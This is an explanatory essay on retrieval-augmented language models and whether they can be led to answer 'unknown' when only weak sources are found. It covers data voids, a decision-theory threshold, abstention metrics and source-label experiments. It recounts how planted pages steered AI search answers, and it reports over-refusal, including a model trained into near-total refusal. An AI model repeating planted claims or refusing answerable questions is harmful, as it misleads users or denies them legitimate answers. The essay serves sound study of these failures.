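# Can retrieval-augmented language models be made to answer "unknown" when only low-authority sources are available?

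## Retrieval, source authority and the answer "unknown"

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a program looks up documents on a question and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. AI search assistants such as Perplexity work this way, as do Google's AI Overviews and many chatbots on the websites of companies and public bodies. The method gives a model access to facts that are newer or more obscure than its training data, and it lets readers check an answer against its sources. But the answer also depends on which documents the program finds, and for an obscure question that may be a single anonymous post. The model can repeat the post's claim, repeat it with a warning, or reply that the answer is unknown. Developers and users can tell a model to prioritize authoritative sources, but this may not make it answer "unknown"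 when there are none, because the instruction does not cover that case.

### From the query to the answer

At its simplest, a RAG system retrieves the pages that best match a query, adds the relevant text from them to the query, and has the model generate a response (Memon and West, *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, 2024). *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service, before its relaunch. The service answers the public's questions about the European Union from an archive of about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved. A model called an encoder turns each article into a long list of numbers in advance, and does the same with each question as it comes in. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can find the articles nearest to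 the question. It puts these articles in the prompt, the language model's input text, together with the question and some standing instructions. One of Google's Gemini models then writes an answer and cites the articles. The service also has a web-search mode, in which the model writes its own search queries and chooses which pages to use.

The matching step compares texts by meaning and doesn't consider who wrote them or whether they are true. Web search engines also use signals of quality, such as links from other sites, but they usually don't pass those scores to the model, which sees only the top-ranked pages. The model's only other resource is its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. For an obscure subject, this is often close to nothing, and the answer then depends entirely on the retrieved pages.

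### What the model can tell about a source

A model can judge a source from four things in the prompt: the web address, the publisher's name, metadata such as the author and date, and the style of the text. The first three are easy to lose. Developers often split long documents into short passages before indexing them, so the byline and the sentence that answers the question end up in different passages. An index can store the publisher and date with every passage, but they reach the model only if the prompt template includes them. If the template includes only the text, passages from a government register and a forum differ only in their wording, and anyone can imitate official wording.

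A web address can also make a source look more reliable than it is. In May 2024 many people shared a screenshot of an AI Overview on the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to *AI Overviews*, Google's post about the episode, practically nobody had asked this before and hardly any serious page discussed it. But a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the question, and the overview linked to that company's site, which looks like a reasonable source on rocks if judged only by its address.

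Readers also lose some of the information. A results page full of blogs and fringe forums at least looks odd, but a composed answer hides that warning sign, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), a controlled study of search assistants.

### Authority, reliability, popularity and relevance

An invented question helps to keep these apart: what is the weight limit on the Vessing Bridge, a small bridge on a country road?

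A source's authority is its standing, which is different from its reliability, or how often it is right. The county's register of bridges has authority on this question because the county sets the limit and has to answer for mistakes. A retired engineer who posts anonymously about local bridges could be right 49 times out of 50 and still have no authority. Conversely, Evrópuvefur's archive has excellent standing, but its articles date from 2011 to 2013, and expert reviewers flagged at least one source as outdated in 16 of the 262 archive-based answers they examined.

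Popularity is how many people read a page or link to it. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest to top Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. The blogger Anil Dash beat the professionals with one post, mostly by asking readers to link to it. Relevance is how closely a text matches the question. A forum thread titled "Vessing Bridge weight limit?" matches better than the county register, a table of several hundred bridges, so a retrieval program may well rank the thread higher.

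Authority matters in practice because it is a guide to reliability. A user new to a source cannot count its past errors but can often see who is responsible for it. People disagree about who should judge a source's authority, and Einarsson and colleagues warn that scrutiny of sources can gradually become editorial control.

### Four evidence conditions

Retrieval for the bridge question can turn out in four ways.

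| Condition | What retrieval returns |
| --- | --- |
| Authoritative source | The county register, which gives 12 tonnes |
| Conflict | The county register, which gives 12 tonnes, and an anonymous forum post, which gives 18 |
| Low-authority-only | The forum post and an unsigned travel page, both of which give 18 tonnes |
| No answer | Pages about the bridge's history, none of which mentions a limit |

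When the model has the register, it should answer 12 tonnes. If the register and the post conflict, an authority instruction has a clear purpose, which is to make the model follow the register. Researchers call this kind of disagreement a knowledge conflict, and they also use the term when a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

When only low-authority sources are available, an instruction to "prefer authoritative sources" doesn't prevent a model from answering. The model can compare the forum post with the travel page, pick whichever looks more authoritative, and answer 18 tonnes while still following the instruction. Only an instruction that sets a minimum standard for sources rules out that answer.

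The low-authority-only case is also easy to confuse with the no-answer case, since the system lacks good evidence in both. Many RAG systems instruct the model to answer from the documents and to decline if they do not contain the answer. This works when no passage states a weight limit. But if an anonymous post states a limit of 18 tonnes, the documents do contain an answer, so the instruction does not lead the model to decline. Any later check that the answer matches its source will also pass, because the post states the same figure. A system can therefore do very well on tests with missing information and still repeat whatever an anonymous post contains.

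The Icelandic evaluation comes close to a direct comparison of the two. From May to July 2026, five reviewers with a background in European affairs examined answers to 287 questions about Iceland and the EU. The Gemini-based system had answered each question once from the archive and once from the web. The archive, frozen in 2013, often had nothing on current events, and 70% of the archive answers contained a stock sentence saying there was not enough information, compared with about 1% of the web answers. The web nearly always had something relevant, but the reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness.

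This is only a loose match for the case where only low-authority sources are available. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average and about a tenth of them were flagged, so most answers had some respectable support. The two modes also used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap between 70% and 1%. Einarsson and colleagues read all 18 web answers that a reviewer had marked as failing to address the question. A few came closer to the low-authority case, because the model had still written an answer when it had just one poor source, in one instance a blog that campaigned against holding the referendum on accession talks.

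The ability of these systems to decline when there is no answer is fairly recent. In January and February 2024, Memon and West asked Perplexity AI and Arc Search about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, and both products confidently described it with false citations.

### Data voids

When a search on the open web finds only low-authority sources, the cause is usually a data void, a search topic on which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term. *Data Voids*, an October 2019 report by Golebiewski and danah boyd, describes how manipulators exploit these gaps. According to a passage from the report quoted in Diggit Magazine's *Data voids*, searchers arrive at "low quality or low authority content because that's the only content available".

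Many voids are mundane. The first version of the report, by Golebiewski and boyd (2018), gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town with roughly 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Nobody had tampered with these results, but somebody easily could, since a new page with the town's name and a little search optimisation would probably reach the first page.

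The 2019 report sorts the voids that manipulators use into five types. With breaking news, people suddenly search for information before any reporter has written a story. Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin and surround with their own pages before the public hears of them. Outdated terms are ones that people still search for after serious writers have stopped using them. With fragmented concepts, two phrases for nearly the same thing lead to separate clusters of pages, each with its own political frame. Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded searches that keep returning bad pages until someone publishes good ones.

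The shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017 is an example of the first type. According to the report, as reproduced by Nieman Lab, a loose network of people set out to tie the gunman to left-wing groups. They posted on Twitter and Reddit first because they knew that search engines raise content from those sites when nothing else is available. For a short while, searches about the gunman's motives returned only low-authority sources. Once news organisations had published their own reports, the same query returned strong sources alongside the rumours. Whether a question has only low-authority sources therefore depends on when it is asked, and a RAG system that answers correctly one day may have had no good basis for an answer the day before.

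The term "data void" covers both searches that return nothing and searches that return rubbish. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota. Germain told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. One page had moved the question from the no-answer case to the low-authority-only case. This is an anecdote, with no record of model versions or of how often the trick worked. A Business Insider reporter also tried to take over the title with a rival page and failed. Germain's explanation is that by then the first claim also appeared in several blog posts and in a BBC article that had called it untrue.

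Search engines had mostly left this problem to their users. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd writes that at the time of the original research, search engines never indicated when there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. By 2023, Google was placing warning banners above some results that were poor, off-topic or changing fast. Even without a banner, users could look through the results and draw their own conclusions. A RAG system reads the results for the user, so it needs its own way to respond to a data void.

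### A plain answer, a hedged answer and "unknown"

Suppose retrieval has returned only the forum post and the travel page. A plain answer is "The limit is 18 tonnes." A hedged answer gives the figure with a warning about its support, as in "An anonymous forum post gives 18 tonnes, and I found no official figure." Abstention means giving no answer and saying so, as in "unknown" or "I don't know". Some replies are borderline, such as "Unknown, although one forum post mentions 18 tonnes." It makes sense to count that as a hedged answer, since it still gives the reader a number.

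A good hedge keeps the information from the post and shows the reader how much to trust it. It has to be specific, because a phrase like "according to online sources" describes the county register as well. It also works only if someone reads the warning, and a route-planning program that extracts just the number from the reply will lose it. Answering "unknown" avoids that problem but discards a figure that may be correct. The better choice depends on how likely the post is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do, which is far more for the driver of a 16-tonne lorry than for someone writing a pub quiz. A system can also be too cautious and reply "unknown" even when it has retrieved the county register, which is called over-refusal.

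### Where an authority instruction can go

A developer can put an authority instruction in the system prompt, which precedes every conversation and is normally hidden from users. A user can put one in the user prompt, the message they type. The developer's instruction applies to everyone but has to cover questions nobody has asked yet. The user knows the stakes of their question and can write "I am about to drive a lorry across, so use official sources only", though few people think of doing so. Either instruction can ask the model to prefer authoritative sources, to rate them, or to require them, and it can grant or omit permission to answer "unknown". For the bridge question, "prefer official sources" still allows an answer of 18 tonnes, while "use only official sources, and reply 'unknown' if none of them states the limit" rules it out.

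The prompt for the Icelandic service's web-search mode included an authority instruction of the "prefer" kind. It steered the model towards reputable and primary sources, listed trusted domains, and warned against blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. In April 2026 Einarsson and colleagues tested its effect on Gemini 3 Pro by running all 287 questions twice, once with the full prompt and once without the section on source selection. The section raised the share of citations that went to the listed domains from 12% to 21%. That is a weak effect for an explicit instruction, since nearly four in five citations still went elsewhere, although unlisted domains are not necessarily bad sources. The comparison counted citations and not refusals, and it does not show whether the model ignored the list or searched the listed domains and found nothing on the question.

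## When a weak source justifies an answer

A simple rule from decision theory can favor answering from a weak source over saying "unknown", depending on how likely the source is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "unknown" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero, and therefore better than "unknown", only when

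p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the system should answer whenever p is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 with c = 3 and to 0.9 with c = 9. If there is no penalty for mistakes (c = 0), the threshold is zero, and the system should answer whenever its guess has any chance of being right.

The rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. A machine that reads characters can reject a smudged one instead of guessing, which researchers still call the reject option. Chow's rule also allows for a penalty for rejecting, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold in terms of the penalties for rejecting, being right and being wrong. If "unknown" scores −d instead of 0, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). The lower threshold matters for a user who has nowhere else to look. With c = 3 and d = 1, it is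 0.5 instead of 0.75.

The rule is optimal only if the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found it performs badly when the estimates are far off. The estimates needn't be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The harder problem for a RAG system is that p depends on the reliability of the source, and an anonymous post has no record of past errors from which to estimate it.

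### One post, three posts and three copies

Suppose the odds that the Vessing Bridge is closed this week are even before the system reads anything, and that anonymous posts on such matters are right 60% of the time, whether or not the bridge is closed. A post that reports a closure is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so one post turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.

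Three independent posts multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, giving odds of 3.375 to 1, or a probability of about 0.77. Posts are independent if one author's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If two of the posts are copies of the first, the probability stays at 0.60.

| Posts reporting the closure | Probability if the prior is 0.50 | Probability if the prior is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
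| One | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Three, independent | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Three copies of one post | 0.60 | 0.07 |

With an even prior and c = 3, only the three independent posts justify answering "closed". With c = 1, a single post is enough, and with c = 9, it takes six independent posts.

In practice, a system can rarely determine whether posts are independent. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to independence and copying. Copies always agree, but three independent posts of this quality agree only 28% of the time, so agreement is a sign of copying. The probability of a closure is then 0.64, hardly more than with one post. It would exceed 0.75 only if the initial probability of independence were above 96%. Counting pages is therefore a poor substitute for tracing their sources. Experiments have also found that repetition sways models.

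The right-hand column covers an implausible claim, such as the closure of a bridge that is open 95% of the time. Three independent posts raise the probability of a closure only to 0.15, and it would take ten to pass 0.75. After three posts, the bridge is still open with a probability of 0.85, so at c = 3 the system should answer "open" rather than "unknown", even though every post it retrieved reports a closure. To do that it needs a sound prior, which its parametric knowledge may not supply for an obscure bridge.

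Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers. Suppose the bridge has one of ten equally likely weight limits, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. If two independent posts give the same figure, the probability that it is correct is 0.95, because two authors would seldom make the same mistake by chance. They might well make it for another reason, such as both remembering a limit that the county has since changed.

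### The case for a strict policy and the case for hedging

Answering "unknown" whenever all the sources are of a weak kind differs from calibrated abstention, which means declining only when the chance of being right is too low for the stakes. At c = 3, both policies lead to "unknown" for a single post that is right 60% of the time. But under the strict policy, the model also answers "unknown" when it has the three independent posts, or the anonymous engineer who is right 49 times out of 50, which is reliable enough even at c = 9. The strict policy can also let through answers that should be withheld, because an official page that is years out of date passes a test of authority but may still fall below the threshold.

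The strict policy works best when mistakes are very harmful. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests c = 100 for medical diagnosis and c = 1 for homework help, which puts the thresholds at 0.99 and 0.5. Hardly any anonymous post is 99% likely to be right, so for medical questions the strict policy gives nearly the same replies as calibrated abstention, without anyone having to estimate a probability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of scientific claims, also treats errors as unequal. It penalizes affirming an unsupported claim more than rejecting a supported one, and does not penalize abstaining. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) classes legal cases and medical guidelines as high-stakes and requires a citation for every factual assertion, though if the citation is to a forum post, the forum would still need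 to be checked.

*New sources of inaccuracy* lists cases in which false output has already done damage, including misleading text that OpenAI's Whisper inserted into transcripts of medical conversations. This case shows the harm errors can do in medicine, but Whisper made the text up rather than taking it from a poor source.

When an answer could damage someone's reputation, the harm falls on a person who never agreed to the risk, and hedging does little to reduce it. "An anonymous post accuses this doctor of fraud" still spreads the accusation. Manipulation is another reason to be strict. A figure of 60% for ordinary posts can't be used to judge a page that someone planted in a data void because nothing there would contradict it.

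A hedged answer is better than "unknown" when no authority has written about the subject. The only instructions for repairing a discontinued synthesizer may be in a forum thread, and the only account of a village custom may be on a local blog. A strict policy would answer "unknown" to such questions indefinitely, whereas on new topics it would do so only until authoritative sources appeared. The policy would most harm people whose language, town or illness has been ignored by institutions. Declining to answer also does more harm in these cases because the user has no authoritative source to consult instead, which lowers the threshold for answering.

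A hedge also helps because the rule requires c, which the system seldom has. If the hedge accurately describes how well supported the figure is, readers can apply their own thresholds. Some readers ignore warnings, which weakens this argument, but declining to answer can influence readers too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of news headlines in which an "unsure" verdict from a language model did not have a neutral effect.

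When only weak sources are available, a reasonable policy is for the model to answer "unknown" on medicine, law and accusations against named people, and to give hedged answers to low-stakes questions that no authority covers. The model should give an unhedged answer only if there is evidence that the weak sources are independent or have been right before.

### Measuring abstention

Several measures are needed to judge whether a system declines in the right cases.

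- Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers.
- Error among answered questions is the share of its answers that are wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues call this selective risk.
- Abstention precision is the share of its refusals that were correct, meaning that it should have declined those questions.
- Abstention recall is the share of the questions it should have declined that it did decline.
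- The over-refusal rate is the share of the questions it should have answered that it declined.

The last three depend on a standard for when the system should decline to answer. A tester can set a threshold or deliberately remove the evidence.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and c = 3. The system has good documents for 40 of them and would answer all 40 correctly. It has only weak documents for the other 60, and half of its answers to those would be wrong. It should answer the 40 and decline the 60.

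| System | Declined | Error among answered | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Over-refusal | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 0 | 30% | – | 0% | 0% | −20 |
| Declines 60 at random | 60 | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | −8 |
| Declines 54 weak cases and 6 good ones | 60 | 7.5% | 90% | 90% | 15% | 28 |
| Declines everything | 100 | – | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

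The two middle systems have the same abstention rate, but one is useful and the other would do better if it answered no questions. Random refusals leave the error rate among answered questions at 30%, the same as with no refusals. The system in the last row has perfect recall but no value.

In November 2026 Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same evidence for 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the correct verdict on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family did so on 156. The larger models declined to give a verdict far more often and were no more accurate when they gave one. When the researchers supplied only unrelated passages, models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The test did not compare strong and weak sources.

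*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an extreme case of over-refusal. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on problems with numerical answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. With c at about 9.4, the model declined at least 99% of new problems by the end of both training runs, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

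### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because standard tests reward guessing. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text but can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

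Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which amounts to setting c = 0. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of a birthday, where a random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so models keep guessing.

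Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues note that such grading still rewards a guess when a search produces no confident answer. When the only source is a low-authority post, a system maximizes its expected accuracy score by repeating the post's claim unless another answer is more likely, however small the chance that the claim is true.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a revised version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite making nearly four times as many errors. With c = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.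 More than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, so even it would have scored higher by declining every question. This can't be inferred from its abstention rate alone.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by always declining.

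In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing makes a commercial objection, arguing that users would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Xing reports that people in a Salt Lake City air-quality project engaged less with displays that showed uncertainty than with displays that showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved wrong. The 30% is a guess about everyday use, and the air-quality project is a single anecdote. Still, developers do face pressure to keep users, and a hedged answer would relieve some of it.

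*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two experimentally. The distinction matters because new scoring can't help a model that cannot tell which of its answers are unreliable.

Tests of the remedy have been discouraging so far. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics, medical and science questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. This may differ from the SimpleQA result because the questions were exam problems rather than obscure facts, or because the models were different.

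Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main test covered twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With this instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Many of the refusals were also unnecessary. At a threshold of 0.5, the models given this instruction answered only 7% of the questions. Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's own estimate of its chance of being right, corrected with the known answers to the test questions. This method answered 46% of the questions, 71% of them correctly.

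In another test, Moon told the model how likely a candidate answer was to be right and what the threshold was. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold hardly changed their decisions about their own answers.

In all these tests of stated penalties, the models could decline to answer, but they had no retrieved documents and no authority instruction. The results still suggest that when only low-authority sources are available, adding "or reply 'unknown'" to an authority instruction may make a model refuse much more often without making it any better at telling which posts are worth repeating.

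## Experiments that change the source label

A model can decline to repeat a weak source's claim only if something about the source affects its answer. Researchers test for this by holding a claim fixed and changing the name attached to it. Most of these experiments give the model two sources that disagree, or make it pick an answer. They measure which source the model follows, and few measure whether it declines to follow any.

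*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study, varied the text of passages and omitted the names of their sources. It asked models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and supplied two real web passages, one supporting each answer. A passage's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding an opening line that stated the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or lowered it. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant v1 and three open models of the LLaMA-2 generation, all from 2023.

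The prompts omitted web addresses, required a yes or no answer, and told the models to use only the supplied text. The experiment therefore tested the effects of style and relevance, and the models could not judge a publisher or decline to answer. The results suggest that in a RAG system whose prompt template leaves out the source, the forum thread titled "Vessing Bridge weight limit?" might have an advantage over the county register both when the program retrieves documents and when the model answers.

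### Government, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source's name. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, companies and other entities. The two tables in a pair differ in one value. For example, one lists Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model has to say which is right. Its parametric knowledge can't help, because Sarah Kim doesn't exist, and the tables have no writing style to judge.

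The sources are invented too, so that a model's existing associations with a particular newspaper don't affect the results. There are four types: government bodies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with ordinary names. Schuster and colleagues found that the models could tell the types apart at least 98% of the time.

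Their measure compares the model's answer before and after the names appear. Let P(A | no names) be the probability that the model gives to answer A when neither table has a source, and P(A | names) the probability once both do. The source preference is

SP = P(A | names) − P(A | no names).

Suppose a model gives the first of two dates a probability of 0.55, and this rises to 0.80 when the registry's name appears above that date and a social media handle appears above the other. The model's "preference" for the registry means only this increase of 25 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any tendency to favor a particular date, and showing each pair in both orders offsets any tendency to favor the first or second table.

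The test covered 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and have 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of the 13 favored both types of institution over both types of individual. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and rewording the prompt did not change it. No model favored one type of source over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

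All the models also tended to side with newspapers that had a larger circulation and accounts that had more followers. The effect disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favoring large numbers. This preference is only partly useful for a RAG system, because an account can have many followers and no authority.

Even a weak source label could help a claim. Every model favored a fact from any of the four source types, including arbitrary social media handles, over one marked "No source available". The effect depended on that wording. When the researchers left the header blank instead, individuals' names helped in only some models.

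Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without presenting conflicting facts. Across 15 contrasts and 13 models, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the test with conflicting facts in 139 of 195 cases, and the opposite preference in 38. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, sided with younger people when facts conflicted but rated older people as more credible when asked. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model how it will treat forum posts.

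### When weak sources repeat a claim

The ranking was easy to overturn. A further experiment paired a government table with social media sources that gave a different value, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| Social media evidence | Average shift from the original preference, in points | Side the models then favored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
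| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |
| One table that names two different users | 6.17 | Government |

The first and last rows contain the same evidence, since two users give the same value in both, and differ only in how many times the table appears. The middle row contains less evidence, because one user says the same thing twice, yet it moved the models almost as far as two users with a table each. The models responded mostly to the copying, which is nearly the opposite of how independent posts should be weighed.

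This is a problem for data voids, because pages on an obscure subject often copy one another. If a retrieval program returns five copies of an anonymous post, it gives the model the kind of repetition that outweighed a government source here. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would solve the problem in this experiment, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, but copies on the web are seldom word for word.

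Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but restored the original ranking only in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training compared only the probabilities of the two answers, so it could not have taught the model to decline to answer.

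### The option "Can't be answered"

Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison of source types with "Can't be answered" as a third option. This part of their work bears most directly on whether a model will say "unknown". The table gives the average probability that seven of the 13 models assigned to that option.

| Model | Without source names | With source names | Change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
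| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8% | 40.2% | +10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2% | 55.9% | +9.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1% | 12.1% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 2.8% | +0.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0% | 9.5% | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 45.8% | −13.6 |

Seven of the 13 models stayed below 4% in both conditions. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences, because OLMo-2-32B almost never chose the option, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B chose it about half the time.

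These probabilities of answering "unknown" are too low for the evidence the models had. Without source names, nothing favors either date, so an answer has at most an even chance of being right. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the model should decline every time. Even Qwen2.5-32B, the most cautious of the 13 models in this condition, fell well short of that.

When sources are named, the best response depends on which two are paired. A model has reason to answer when a registry contradicts an anonymous user, but much less when a private individual does. Four of the six possible pairings of the four source types set an institution against an individual, so a well-calibrated model should answer "unknown" less often on average when the names appear. The average rate of "unknown" answers fell clearly in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, rose by about ten points in Qwen2.5-14B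 and Qwen2.5-72B, and hardly changed in most of the others.

Schuster and colleagues report a single average for each model. A model might decline more often when both sources are weak and less often when one is strong, and the two changes would cancel out in that average. Only one of the six pairings, a named person against a social media user, has two weak sources, and the appendix doesn't report it separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the ten-point rise in Qwen2.5-14B was a response to weak sources or to something else, such as the longer prompt.

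A separate figure for that pairing would still not show whether models abstain when only low-authority sources are available, because the two sources disagree. A model could abstain because of the disagreement and still repeat a single anonymous user's claim when no other source contradicts it. The models in the abstention test also had no instruction about source authority and had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step.

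### Newer models and stated reliability

More recent experiments use a simpler method, adding one sentence to the prompt that says somebody chose a particular wrong answer. They include no retrieved documents, but they test newer models, and some of the added sentences state how reliable the source is.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a sentence saying that either a subject expert or most people had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without that sentence. The models switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and 12.5% of the time when it was attributed to most people. The rate for the expert ranged from 17.0% in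 GPT-5.4 to 66.0% in Gemma-4-31B.

In another condition the sentence gave the source's record, and the models differed widely in their response to it.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The figures are again the rates of switching to the wrong option. Gemma-4-31B largely ignored a poor source and often followed a good one, which is reasonable even though the good source was wrong. Qwen3-32B followed all three sources about equally. Telling such a model that a source is unreliable is unlikely to make it decline to answer, because the warning has no visible effect on its answers.

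*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a stricter test of the same ability. A Gemma and a Qwen model were told that an independent predictor was right 25% of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. On a four-option question, such a predictor names any given option with probability 0.25 whether or not that option is correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the hint should not change the probability of any option. Both models still moved substantially toward the option the predictor named, even when told that it was right 0% of the time, which rules that option out.

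The most recent models were better at telling sources apart. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. These models followed a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose, and they followed experts and reference works far more than they followed the user. They were especially likely to accept a wrong answer from a lookup tool. Many RAG systems deliver retrieved pages as search tool output, so a forum post may gain some weight from arriving this way. This is a conjecture, because the tool in the experiment returned a bare answer rather than a page with a publisher.

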